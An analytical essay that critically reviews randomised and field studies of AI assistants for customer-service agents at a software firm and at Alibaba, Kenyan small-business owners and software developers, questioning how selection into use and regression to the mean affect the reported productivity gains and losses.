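Agents followed 38 per cent of the suggestions on average, and the middle half of agents followed between 23 and 50 per cent. Output rose by about 10 per cent among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by close to 25 per cent among the fifth who followed the most. Following suggestions may have caused the extra gain. Agents may also have followed the assistant more when its suggestions suited them, which would be selection on gains, or compliant agents may have improved more for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They add that the agents who were most reluctant at first raised their use by more than half within five months, as one would expect if they were finding the advice useful.

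Top performers increased their use of suggestions as quickly as other agents did, even though their output didn't rise and their quality fell slightly. Agents with more than a year in the job were more sceptical at first, following 30 per cent of suggestions compared with 37 per cent among the newest agents, but that difference was gone after five months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that top performers came to over-rely on the assistant, sending adequate suggestions instead of taking the time to write something better. This could eventually make the assistant worse too, since the developer trains it on top agents' chats.

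When occasional software failures took the assistant offline, agents who had followed it closely still finished chats faster than they had before they ever used it, while those who had mostly ignored it did not. The first group may well have learned from practice with good suggestions. But agents had chosen how closely to follow the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect who was keen to learn. The estimates are also noisy because failures were rare.

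### Random access at Alibaba

The Alibaba experiment assigned an AI assistant at random instead of leaving the choice to managers. Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 agents who handled complaints and returns on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. All had been in the job for less than a year, about four months on average. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 of them had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models. At the start of a chat, it suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution in a separate box. The agent could send the text with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

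The work was quicker and more routine than American software support. Chats lasted under eight minutes on average, agents usually had two or three open at once, and more than three-quarters of cases were about refunds. Alibaba's standard procedures also limited what an agent could offer.

On an average day, agents with access used a suggestion in 28.7 per cent of their chats. About 18 per cent of these agents never used one, and 6 per cent used one in every chat. The table compares the effect of having access with the effect of use, defined here as going from using AI in no chats to using it in all of them.

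| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | none detected | none detected |

Customers were slightly happier, but the number who came back did not change. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what agents could offer. The assistant helped agents get to the point and lead the conversation, but the refund rules stayed the same, so customers who weren't entitled to a refund still didn't get one, though they found out sooner.

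The right-hand column depends on the exclusion assumption, that access affects customers only through use. Ni and colleagues tested this on agents who had access but never used the assistant. The result for speed of diagnosis is reassuring, because these agents became no faster. The result for ratings is much less so. These agents' estimated change in ratings was +0.039, almost the same as the +0.042 for everyone with access, and it missed significance because it was less precise. Agents who refuse a tool are not a random group, so their ratings may have risen for some unrelated reason. But the test leaves real doubt about whether the higher ratings came from using the suggestions.

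### Weaker agents used it more

Ni and colleagues measured the agents' baseline performance by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment, then divided them into fifths on that measure. Use of the assistant was about twice as common in the lowest fifth as in the highest.

| Baseline quintile | Share of chats with AI | Effect of access on rating | Effect of use on rating |
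|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | +0.812 | +2.144 |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.185 | +0.636 |
| Third | 21.9% | +0.076 | +0.321 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.024 | −0.126 |
| Highest | 18.3% | −0.283 | −1.514 |

The estimates are statistically significant for every quintile except the fourth. Access also shortened chats by 5.9 per cent in the lowest quintile, with no detectable change in the top two. In the highest quintile, the share of customers who came back with the same problem rose by 0.9 percentage points.

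Imas's survey of the research found that voluntary use of AI is usually more common among people who already have an advantage. At Alibaba, however, agents with low ratings used it more. One likely reason is that suggestions appeared for every agent, so nobody had to find a tool, pay for it or think of a question. Agents who were newer to the job or handled fewer chats at once also used it more, but the link with low ratings remained after Ni and colleagues controlled for both factors.

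High performers seem to have trusted the assistant less. Alibaba surveyed agents anonymously five months later, and about half of the 35 top-ranked agents who left comments raised concerns about accuracy. However, the survey is not a reliable measure of when agents used the assistant. Two-thirds of respondents said they tended to follow it when they were busiest, but the experiment's logs show that agents used it slightly less when they had more chats open.

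Multiplying each quintile's effect of use by its rate of use should roughly reproduce its effect of access, and it does:

lowest quintile: 2.144 × 0.393 = +0.84

highest quintile: −1.514 × 0.183 = −0.28

Suppose Alibaba had required its top agents to use the assistant as often as the weakest ones did. Their loss would then be

−1.514 × 0.393 = −0.60

or about twice what they suffered when they were free to decide. On these figures the agents sorted themselves sensibly. Those who gained most used the assistant most, and the reluctance of the top agents spared them half the damage. A manager who saw the average improvement and made use compulsory would have undone that.

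This forecast assumes that every additional chat with AI does the same harm. If top agents were already choosing the chats where a suggestion helped, requiring them to use AI more often would add chats where it was less useful, and the loss would be larger than forecast. If the harm came from unfamiliarity with the tool, more practice might reduce it. We can't tell from the experiment whether either is true, because Alibaba randomised which agents had access to the suggestions but let them decide in each chat whether to use them.

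The estimated effects of use also look too large to take literally for a tool that offers suggestions on refund queries. Before the experiment, the average rating was 2.18 in the lowest quintile of agents and 4.01 in the highest. If every agent used the assistant in every chat, the lowest quintile's average would rise by 2.144 to about 4.3, above where the highest quintile started, and the highest quintile's would fall by 1.514 to about 2.5, close to where the lowest started.

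### The explanation from switching between chats

Suggestions can make good agents worse even when agents are free to ignore them. Ni and colleagues propose that the suggestions disrupt the way top agents handle several customers at once. In their account, these agents deal with the opening of one chat quickly, then turn to another and leave the first customer waiting.

The message logs fit this account. Among top agents, use of the assistant was associated with about 24 per cent more time away from a given chat, though this overall figure is only weakly significant. The increase came after the opening stage, once the assistant had stopped making suggestions. Top agents also replied more slowly in those later stages, by roughly 16 per cent while carrying out the solution and 17 per cent while confirming it. More customers returned within ten minutes, possibly because they had given up on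 a slow chat and started again. When top agents left a chat, about half the time they went to one that was just beginning.

Ni and colleagues also tested four other explanations:

- Top agents may have had harder cases or worse suggestions. The mix of problems hardly changed, and the assistant's diagnosis matched the agent's final record about as often for the top quintile as for the bottom.
- They may have relied too much on bad suggestions. They used fewer suggestions than anyone except the fourth quintile, which had almost the same rate.
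- They may have spent too long deciding whether to accept a suggestion. They took 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 in the lowest quintile.
- They may have had more work than top agents without the assistant. The number of chats they handled, in total and at once, was about the same.

The reply on over-reliance is weaker than it looks, because top agents used the tool less often but showed little skill at ignoring the suggestions that did not fit the case. They used 19.7 per cent of suggestions whose diagnosis matched the problem finally recorded and 15.5 per cent of those whose diagnosis did not, a drop of 4.2 percentage points. Among agents in the lowest quintile, use fell from 40.4 to 37.0 per cent, or 3.4 points. Top agents did cut back more as a proportion of their own use, by about a fifth compared with a twelfth, but for the most part they seem to have been sceptical of all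 suggestions.

The measure of a match is also crude. The researchers sorted suggestions into categories by keyword and counted many generic ones, such as an offer to help, as mismatches, even though an agent who sends one has not necessarily made a mistake.

### What luck alone would do

Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation that is not on the list. Lucky and unlucky scores tend to drift back towards the average, which probably also exaggerated the levelling among the consultants. Some agents in the lowest quintile really were bad at the job, while others had just had a run of angry customers in the weeks before the experiment. The group's average would therefore rise in the following weeks even without AI, and the top group's average would fall because some of its agents had been lucky.

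Luck can substantially affect an agent's average customer rating. Customers rated only about 15 per cent of chats, so a treated agent had on average about 38 ratings in the four weeks that determined the quintile. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 on a five-point scale, so many customers must have chosen the extremes. An average of 38 ratings will typically differ from the agent's true level by about 0.3 points.

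The remedy, as in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, is a control group. Here that means subtracting the change among control agents in the same quintile:

true effect in a quintile = change among its treated agents − change among its control agents

For this the statistical model must let each quintile follow its own course over time. The model that Ni and colleagues describe does not. It has a term for each agent's usual level, some control variables, a term for each day that is common to all quintiles, and a separate effect of access for each quintile. The unlucky control agents who bounce back and the lucky ones who slip are pooled in the common daily term, where they largely cancel out. The rebound of the treated agents then ends up in the estimated effect of the assistant:

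estimated effect in a quintile ≈ true effect + (that quintile's own drift − average drift)

Ni and colleagues write that random assignment compares treated and control agents within the top quintile. That would be the right comparison, but the terms they list for these estimates don't produce it. Judging by the following figures, luck seems to have affected the estimates.

| Baseline quintile | Treated agents' rating before | Rating during | Change | Estimated effect of access |
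|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.184 | 2.981 | +0.797 | +0.812 |
| Second | 2.881 | 3.145 | +0.264 | +0.185 |
| Third | 3.271 | 3.406 | +0.135 | +0.076 |
| Fourth | 3.637 | 3.666 | +0.029 | −0.024 |
| Highest | 4.008 | 3.846 | −0.162 | −0.283 |

In the lowest quintile, treated agents' ratings improved by 0.797, and the estimated effect is 0.812. An estimate that allowed for a rebound among the control agents should be clearly smaller than the raw improvement. The two figures could be this close only if control agents with equally bad ratings had not improved, which is hard to believe of a group chosen for its low scores. Ni and colleagues publish before-and-after ratings only for treated agents, so readers cannot see how the control agents' ratings changed.

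The quintile estimates are also hard to square with the overall effect. Their simple average is

(0.812 + 0.185 + 0.076 − 0.024 − 0.283) / 5 = 0.153

which is more than three times the overall effect of 0.042. This is not necessarily a contradiction. The model counts days on which an agent received a rating, so a quintile whose agents received few ratings counts for less. If the other four quintiles had equal weight, the lowest would have to supply between 6 and 7 per cent of those days, instead of 20 per cent, for the figures to agree.

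That may be close to the truth. Before the experiment, the average rating was 3.16 when each treated agent counted equally and 3.46 when each rated chat did, so poorly rated agents must have received fewer ratings. Having fewer ratings could reconcile the quintile estimates with the overall effect, but it also makes these agents' averages noisier, and so makes a large rebound in the lowest quintile more likely.

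By a rough calculation, regression to the mean would have lowered the top quintile's average rating by nearly 0.2 even without the assistant. If agents' averages follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest quintiles implies a standard deviation of about 0.65. With 38 ratings per agent, luck would account for about a fifth of the variance. The top quintile was about 0.9 above the middle, and a fifth of that is nearly 0.2. Among top-quintile agents with access to the assistant, the average fell by 0.16.

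Luck of that size would also raise the lowest quintile by nearly 0.2, far less than the 0.8 observed. Luck could explain the whole rise if those agents had only about nine ratings each. They may have had considerably fewer than 38, and beginners who start badly may also improve faster with practice. The assistant could still have helped them, but these figures don't show by how much.

Dividing by a low rate of use then magnifies any error. In the top quintile, it turns −0.283 into −1.514, so each tenth of a point due to luck becomes more than half a point in the estimated effect of use. This probably explains why full use of the assistant appeared to swap the rankings of the best and worst agents. The forecast about compulsory use has the same flaw. Its arithmetic is right, but if the measured harm to top agents was mostly due to luck, making them use the assistant more would not double it.

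The evidence on switching between chats does not rule out regression to the mean either. An agent who has an easy month will probably have good ratings, quick replies and little time away from each customer, and all of these will return to their usual levels together. Ni and colleagues find that ratings are lower when agents spend longer away. They estimate that time away fell by about 30 per cent in the lowest quintile and rose by 24 per cent in the highest, which is the sort of opposite movement that regression to the mean produces.

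Repeat contacts are a somewhat better test, since the researchers did not use them to form the quintiles. But they are related to ratings, and the 0.9-point increase among top agents is not reliably different from the zero effect in the lowest quintile. Ni and colleagues report similar results when they sort agents by another measure, such as speed. This doesn't remove the problem, because an agent's average speed over four weeks is also partly luck.

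### How much of the pattern survives

This does not affect the results for all agents together, because good and bad luck balance out across the group. Access to the assistant sped up diagnosis, raised ratings very slightly and did not reduce repeat contacts. The agents in the Alibaba experiment all had less than a year in the job, and the "top performers" were the best-rated among them, so the results provide little evidence about experienced agents.

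The difference in use also holds up, because luck with customers before the experiment would not make an agent click on suggestions during it. If anything, sorting agents by a noisy measure blurs the relationship, so the true difference in use between weak and strong agents may be wider than 39 against 18 per cent. This is still good evidence that weaker agents rely on AI more when it is offered to them, but it no longer follows that they were right to, because that conclusion depends on trusting the estimated gains.

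Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some of the same difficulty. Their model for skill groups also uses a single time trend, and the agents who never got access have no skill group because the researchers measured skill at the moment of access. As precautions, they averaged the skill index over three months and plotted output before and after access for the top, middle and bottom thirds. Output rose in all three, whereas regression to the mean should have lowered it in the top third.

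This is decent evidence that the gains were real. It doesn't cover the harm, because the plot shows problems resolved per hour, while top agents declined in resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Those declines were small enough that chance could have produced them.

Sorting agents by experience avoids the problem, since long tenure isn't a matter of luck. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in quality among agents with more than a year in the job, which is the best field evidence that an assistant can make good agents worse. But the model they published for this comparison doesn't account for the usual improvement with months on the job, so veterans who had stopped improving could appear to get worse compared with newer colleagues who were still learning.

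The evidence for a levelling effect in customer service comes mainly from beginners at the American software company, who caught up months early. Harm to the best agents is still plausible, since they may settle for adequate text, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, but neither study establishes it. Alibaba has the data to test for it by comparing the top-rated agents who had the assistant with the top quintile of the 3,045 control agents. It could also check whether ratings also fell among top-rated agents who had access but never used the assistant, in which case the suggestions did not cause the decline.

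Alibaba has since tested a system in which workers judge when to take over a chat from the AI, instead of deciding whether to send each suggestion. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports the experiment, which ran on Taobao in August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The AI could handle certain standardised chats by itself, with a human stepping in where necessary. Service became faster and its quality did not materially change.

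## Kenyan business owners who chose what to ask

The customer service agents could ignore the AI's suggestions, but the customer chose the topic of each chat. A business owner with an AI adviser chooses which problems to raise as well as which answers to act on. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested such an adviser in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Weaker businesses did worse with the adviser and stronger ones probably did better, whereas in experiments that set the task, AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers.

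The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI, and kept those who completed three surveys over three months. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses included farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés, and most made between $15 and $340 a month in profit.

The researchers then gave 322 randomly chosen owners an assistant built on GPT-4, available through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and owners could type a number to get more detail. The researchers warned owners that the advice could be wrong and encouraged them to describe their business fully, but let them choose their own questions. The other 318 owners received links to standard business guides, which they seem to have ignored.

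Of the owners with access, 87 per cent sent at least one message, so the effect of using the assistant would be only about 1.15 times the effect of having access to it. Nobody in the control group could use the assistant, but some had ChatGPT. In surveys before the trial, 36 per cent of all owners reported using ChatGPT at least once a week. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 per cent had never used any such tool, which contradicts the survey figure.

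### Losses for weaker businesses, probable gains for stronger ones

Over the next two months, owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in four surveys, and the researchers combined these figures into one index. They had planned in advance to compare owners who were above the median on this index before the trial with those below it. The estimates and confidence intervals in the table come from Otis and colleagues' 2024 working paper, except the interval for the gap, which comes from an earlier draft because the working paper misprints its lower limit. The p-values come from the published version and are adjusted for the number of tests.

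| | Effect of access (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Gap between the effects | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.02 |

The gap is smaller in the version published in *Management Science*, at just over 0.20. Weaker businesses did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the assistant (the working paper said 8 per cent), and stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%". The average effect was close to zero because these losses and gains roughly cancelled out.

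The harm to weaker owners is better established than the gain to stronger ones. Large businesses' takings vary a lot, so the estimate for the stronger half is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes zero. Politeness towards the researchers is also unlikely to explain the harm, since it would have led owners with the assistant to report better results.

Otis and colleagues compared owners who had the assistant with control owners from the same half of the sample. Regression to the mean is therefore not a problem here, though it casts doubt on the Alibaba results for weak and strong agents.

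Chance is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who tries enough subgroups will eventually find one that seems to react differently. But Otis and colleagues had registered only three comparisons: by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Only earlier performance showed a difference, and it survived a correction for testing all three. A separate machine-learning analysis of the same data also found that effects varied between owners, and that strong performers were more common among those predicted to have better results.

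The size of the gap is less certain. The estimate fell from 0.27 in the working paper to nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and just over 0.20 in print, although all three used data from the same trial. It also depends on measuring in shillings. If the assistant had raised everyone's profit by 10 per cent, larger businesses would have gained more shillings than smaller ones, widening the gap. The researchers had also registered a version of the index closer to percentage changes, which gave weaker results, but they set it aside because it is very sensitive to owners who report zero income. Measuring in shillings could exaggerate the gap, but it couldn't turn a gain for weaker owners into a loss.

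### What owners asked and what they did

Otis and colleagues have given two explanations for the split. In the February 2024 draft, they argued that weaker owners asked about harder problems, such as a shop close to bankruptcy, while stronger owners asked how to expand. They scored each question's difficulty by whether it was closer in meaning to a sample question from a business in serious trouble or to one from a business with few problems. Stronger owners' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations lower, but the confidence interval (−0.47 to 0.04) included zero. Imas still gives this explanation.

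In the later versions, the researchers examined the text at three stages and concluded that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

The researchers compared the 4,810 messages that weaker and stronger owners had sent. Weaker owners sent a median of nine and stronger owners eight, and their questions were about the same length. Two people picked out 1,450 exchanges about business, and GPT-4 sorted the questions into ten topics. Each topic came up about equally often in both groups. The researchers also converted each owner's questions into 3,072 numbers representing their meaning, and trained a program to predict from these whether the owner was in the weaker or stronger half. It was right 49 per cent of the time. Always picking the larger group would have been right 52 per cent of the time.

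Next they ran the same checks on the assistant's replies and again found no clear difference. This is unsurprising, because the assistant's only information about a business was what its owner had typed.

Finally, the researchers looked at how owners described recent changes to their businesses. From these descriptions, a program correctly identified whether an owner had the assistant 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for always guessing the larger group. Words from the assistant's advice were more likely to appear in an owner's description, even after allowing for words in the owner's questions. Among weaker owners, the assistant raised the share who mentioned discounts or advertising from 41 to about 53 per cent. Stronger owners with the assistant used about 20 per cent more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which the researchers take as a sign that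 these owners made changes suited to their particular businesses. One of them had started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

This is good evidence that owners acted on the advice, but much weaker evidence that their choice of advice caused the split in profits. The researchers call the text analysis exploratory, and it has several gaps.

- **Similar questions.** The prediction test could easily have missed the difference in difficulty reported in the first draft. A difference of 0.22 standard deviations would, by itself, allow correct predictions only about 54 per cent of the time, and the test's confidence interval runs from 42 to 58 per cent. The first explanation was never strong, but the later test does not refute it.
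- **Harmful discounts.** Without the assistant, 55 per cent of stronger owners mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41 per cent of weaker ones. The assistant therefore brought weaker owners up to about the level of successful ones. If this hurt them, the discounts must have suited their businesses badly or they must have handled them badly, and the analysis shows neither.
- **Keywords.** The search for discounts and advertising also counted words such as "free" and "offer", so an owner who began to "offer" repairs would count as discounting. The surveys asked directly about special offers and advertising, but the researchers report those answers only as part of a sixteen-item index, which showed no consistent effect. Separate results for the two questions would be a better test.

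### The offer was random but the problem was not

Random assignment makes the effect of access trustworthy within each half of the sample. It doesn't make owners ask about the same things. Suppose each owner asks about one problem. The effect of access for a group is then an average over problems, weighted by how often the group raises each one:

effect of access for a group = sum over problems of (share of the group asking about the problem × effect of the advice on that group)

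The first draft used this reasoning to explain how AI could narrow gaps on each task yet widen them overall. In an invented example, advice on expanding a healthy business helps, while advice on rescuing a failing one does harm, perhaps because it costs money the owner doesn't have. The advice has better results for weaker owners than for stronger ones on both problems.

| | Weaker owners | Stronger owners |
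|---|---|---|
| Effect on profit of advice about expanding | +20% | +15% |
| Effect on profit of advice about a rescue | −10% | −15% |
| Share who ask about a rescue | 80% | 10% |
| Effect of access | −4% | +12% |

For weaker owners, the last row is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4, and for stronger owners it is 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 15 = +12. With the same assistant and the same owners, AI would narrow the gap by five points in an experiment that told everyone to ask about expanding, but widen it by sixteen in one that let them choose what to ask.

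This is selection into use inside a randomised trial, and researchers cannot remove it using the trial's data alone. Measuring the effect of rescue advice would require comparing owners who asked for it with similar owners who had no assistant. But the control group asked no questions, so nobody knows which of them would have asked about a rescue. Comparing the owners who did ask with the whole control group would mix the effect of the advice with the effect of the trouble that prompted the question. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign the problem as well as the assistant, or identify each owner's most pressing problem before deciding who gets access.

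Choosing among suggestions has a similar effect even if everyone asks the same question. Suppose the assistant gives each owner two ideas, one that would raise profit by 10 per cent and one that would cut it by 10 per cent. Owners who pick the good idea eight times in ten gain 6 per cent on average, while those who pick it three times in ten lose 4 per cent. If both ideas were good, the choice would hardly matter. Otis and colleagues think the need to choose explains why their result differs from those of earlier experiments, where the AI's output on the set task was either mostly useful or mostly harmful. Owners also have to carry out the advice with whatever money, suppliers and customers they have, whereas a writer can hand in a good draft as it stands.

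### Judgement, money or an old model

In the article for managers, the researchers attribute the split to stronger owners' ability to tell good advice from bad. But instead of that ability, the trial measured earlier revenue and profit, which also depend on savings, location and competition. Random assignment balanced these factors between owners with and without the assistant, but not between weaker and stronger owners. Weaker owners may have chosen just as sensibly but lacked the money to complete a change. Two months is also a short time to judge a change, because an owner pays for new stock or advertising at once but may not see the extra sales until later.

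These explanations are hard to separate in the two conversations that the researchers published in full. A milk seller from the weaker half asked what else to stock and chose other dairy products from the assistant's list. The seller later reported that there was no reliable supplier, then that customers disliked the new products, and finally that yoghurt had not worked. The owner of a fast-food stall, from the stronger half, objected that special dishes would be too expensive for local customers, then asked about the risks of each idea. The stall owner seemed to scrutinise the advice more, but the milk seller had followed a suggestion that suited the business and ran into trouble partly because of supply. A trial that randomly gave some owners a cash grant along with the assistant could test whether money was the obstacle.

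A newer model than GPT-4 might make fewer bad suggestions, so owners' choices could do less harm to their profits. In the example with two ideas, if the bad one cut profit by only 2 per cent, even owners who picked it seven times in ten would gain 1.6 per cent on average. The figures from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what a current assistant would do for a Kenyan shop. A better model would still depend on what the owner told it about local prices and rivals, unless it had access to the business's records. Rivals now have AI too, and if they all follow the same advice to cut prices, perhaps none of them will gain.

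### Later studies of entrepreneurs

None of the follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 repeats the Kenyan design, but some of it is relevant to how people choose tasks for AI. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran an experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups. Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial. They told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and those firms found 44 per cent more uses for it, particularly in product development and strategy. Even ambitious firms had been overlooking possible uses, and information changed what they used AI for. It is unclear whether such information would help struggling shopkeepers choose better problems.

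Inexperienced founders may benefit more from AI when the outcome is starting a business. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) compared types of digital venture that use AI to different degrees, before and after the tools became widely available. According to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), it found that AI increased the number of new ventures most among founders without managerial experience or advanced business education. This is compatible with the Kenyan result, because AI could help a novice launch a business and still give advice the novice struggles to use afterwards.

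The average result looks better when the task is fixed again. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who had practised with an AI tool scored 67.6 per cent on a business plan, compared with 60.5 per cent for those who had not. The comparison covers only 52 students, 16 of them in the control group, and the difference was barely statistically significant. A good plan also does not guarantee a profitable business.

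David Holtz, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice well. He thinks the assistant is "just a few tweaks away" from helping the great majority of owners. Testing this would be cheap, at a few dollars per owner.

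## Software developers who would not work without AI

The Kenyan owners in the control group gave up nothing they already had, but software developers in a similar trial have to put aside a tool they use every day, and many now refuse. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it tried to update an early 2025 experiment that had found AI slowed developers down. The new trial lost so many developers and tasks that METR considers its estimates unreliable.

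### Slower with AI and convinced of the opposite

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed regularly to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

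This design compares tasks done by the same people. It also defines each task before the coin flip, which matters because AI can inflate a count such as lines of code without anyone getting more done.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, 39 per cent among economists and 38 per cent among machine-learning specialists. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual ones, both with AI and without.

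Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. Those who could tell when AI was slowing them down would have stopped using it, so having the option should not have made them slower. Becker and colleagues therefore count overoptimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. Some developers may also have accepted working more slowly because using AI was more comfortable. A few said working with AI took less effort, and 69 per cent kept using Cursor, the AI code editor METR had offered them, after the trial.

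The 19 per cent is an effect of access. In a sample of screen recordings, developers prompted an AI model on about 84 per cent of the tasks where they could, and used AI on 6 per cent of those where they were not supposed to. Dividing by the difference, on the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, gives a rough effect of use:

ln(1.19) / (0.84 − 0.06) = 0.22, or about 25 per cent more time

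The trial is long out of date as a measure of AI tools, because the developers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The setting was also hard for AI, with projects that averaged over a million lines of code and relied on unwritten knowledge. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best, and they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not show that AI slows most developers.

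Some reluctance to work without AI was already apparent in the trial. Becker and colleagues thought that developers who relied heavily on AI might have declined to take part. No one had raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Another has since said that he held back tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to risk doing without it. Unfinished tasks were a smaller concern, since developers did not get to seven tasks without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything slowed down by 21 per cent, much like the rest.

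### Copilot at three companies

Earlier experiments at large companies had found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023, when it was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (batches of changes submitted for review) a developer completed each week.

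| Company | Developers analysed | Effect of use on weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | 19 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | 43 |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | 10 |

The combined estimate has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent. The effect of access was much smaller. Before the control groups got Copilot, developers at Microsoft and Accenture who were offered it completed about 5 per cent more pull requests than those groups, a difference that chance could explain. Many of them had not taken up the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5 per cent of developers with the offer signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised the figure to 42.5 per cent.

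Less experienced developers took up Copilot more readily. By the end of the period studied, 82 per cent of Microsoft developers with below-median time at the company had tried it, compared with 72 per cent of the others, a difference well beyond chance. The less experienced also seemed to gain more from using it, though neither of the following differences was statistically significant. Pull requests rose by 39 per cent among developers with shorter tenure and 13 per cent among longer-serving colleagues, and by 40 per cent among junior staff and 7 per cent among senior staff.

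The effects of access differ significantly by experience, at +15 per cent for newer staff and −5 per cent for longer-serving ones. These figures may have the same flaw as the Alibaba estimates, because Cui and colleagues describe a model with one time trend for everybody, and newer staff may ordinarily improve faster. A loss from access alone would also be odd, since the estimated effect of using Copilot is positive for the longer-serving group. The evidence for selection into use is therefore better than the evidence that those who chose to use AI gained more.

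These results are compatible with METR's first trial, because the company developers varied much more in experience and a count of pull requests can rise when people split their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues found no sign of worse code at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of it, but at Accenture a smaller share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) succeeded.

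Microsoft had to end its experiment early, in April 2023. ChatGPT had come out a few months before, and developers in the control group had started asking for Copilot.

### How the follow-up lost its comparison

METR began its second trial in August 2025, when developers were moving from autocomplete to agents, which can edit files and run programs by themselves. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and AI use was again randomly allowed or disallowed for each. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to trust them.

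| | Change in time when AI was available | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The change among returning developers appears large, but it comes from only the ten members of the original group who were willing to work without AI again. METR (2026) thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, partly because of conversations with participants. It regards the trial itself as very weak evidence about the size of the change.

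Several things went wrong at once, and most of them probably made AI look less useful than it was.

| What happened | Likely error in the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
| More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI | Too small, because the keenest users are missing |
| Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI | Too small, because the tasks where AI helps most are missing |
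| Some developers left AI-free tasks unfinished, and one finished none of them | Too small, if the abandoned tasks were the ones that dragged on |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because less money makes refusing and withholding more tempting |
| Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran | Unclear, because it depends on which minutes they counted |

The pay cut also makes the two trials hard to compare. If the second had paid $150 an hour, more of the keen users might have stayed, and the estimated time saving might have been larger with the same tools.

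Withholding tasks is the easiest of these problems to put into numbers. One developer told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. Suppose, in an invented example, that AI saves 5 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of a developer's tasks and 50 per cent on the other 40 per cent. The true average saving, counting each task equally, is

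0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23 per cent

If the developer withholds half the tasks in the second group, the experiment covers only 80 per cent of the work and finds

(0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 50) / 0.8 = 16 per cent

Random assignment is still valid for the tasks it covers. But the developer has withheld other tasks before assignment, and analysts cannot estimate AI's effect on those tasks by comparing the ones that remain.

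The error grows when enthusiasts refuse to take part in the trial. If they make up a fifth of all developers and would save 50 per cent on average, while the rest would save 23 per cent, the true average is 0.8 × 23 + 0.2 × 50, or about 28 per cent. If every enthusiast refuses, the trial still measures 16 per cent.

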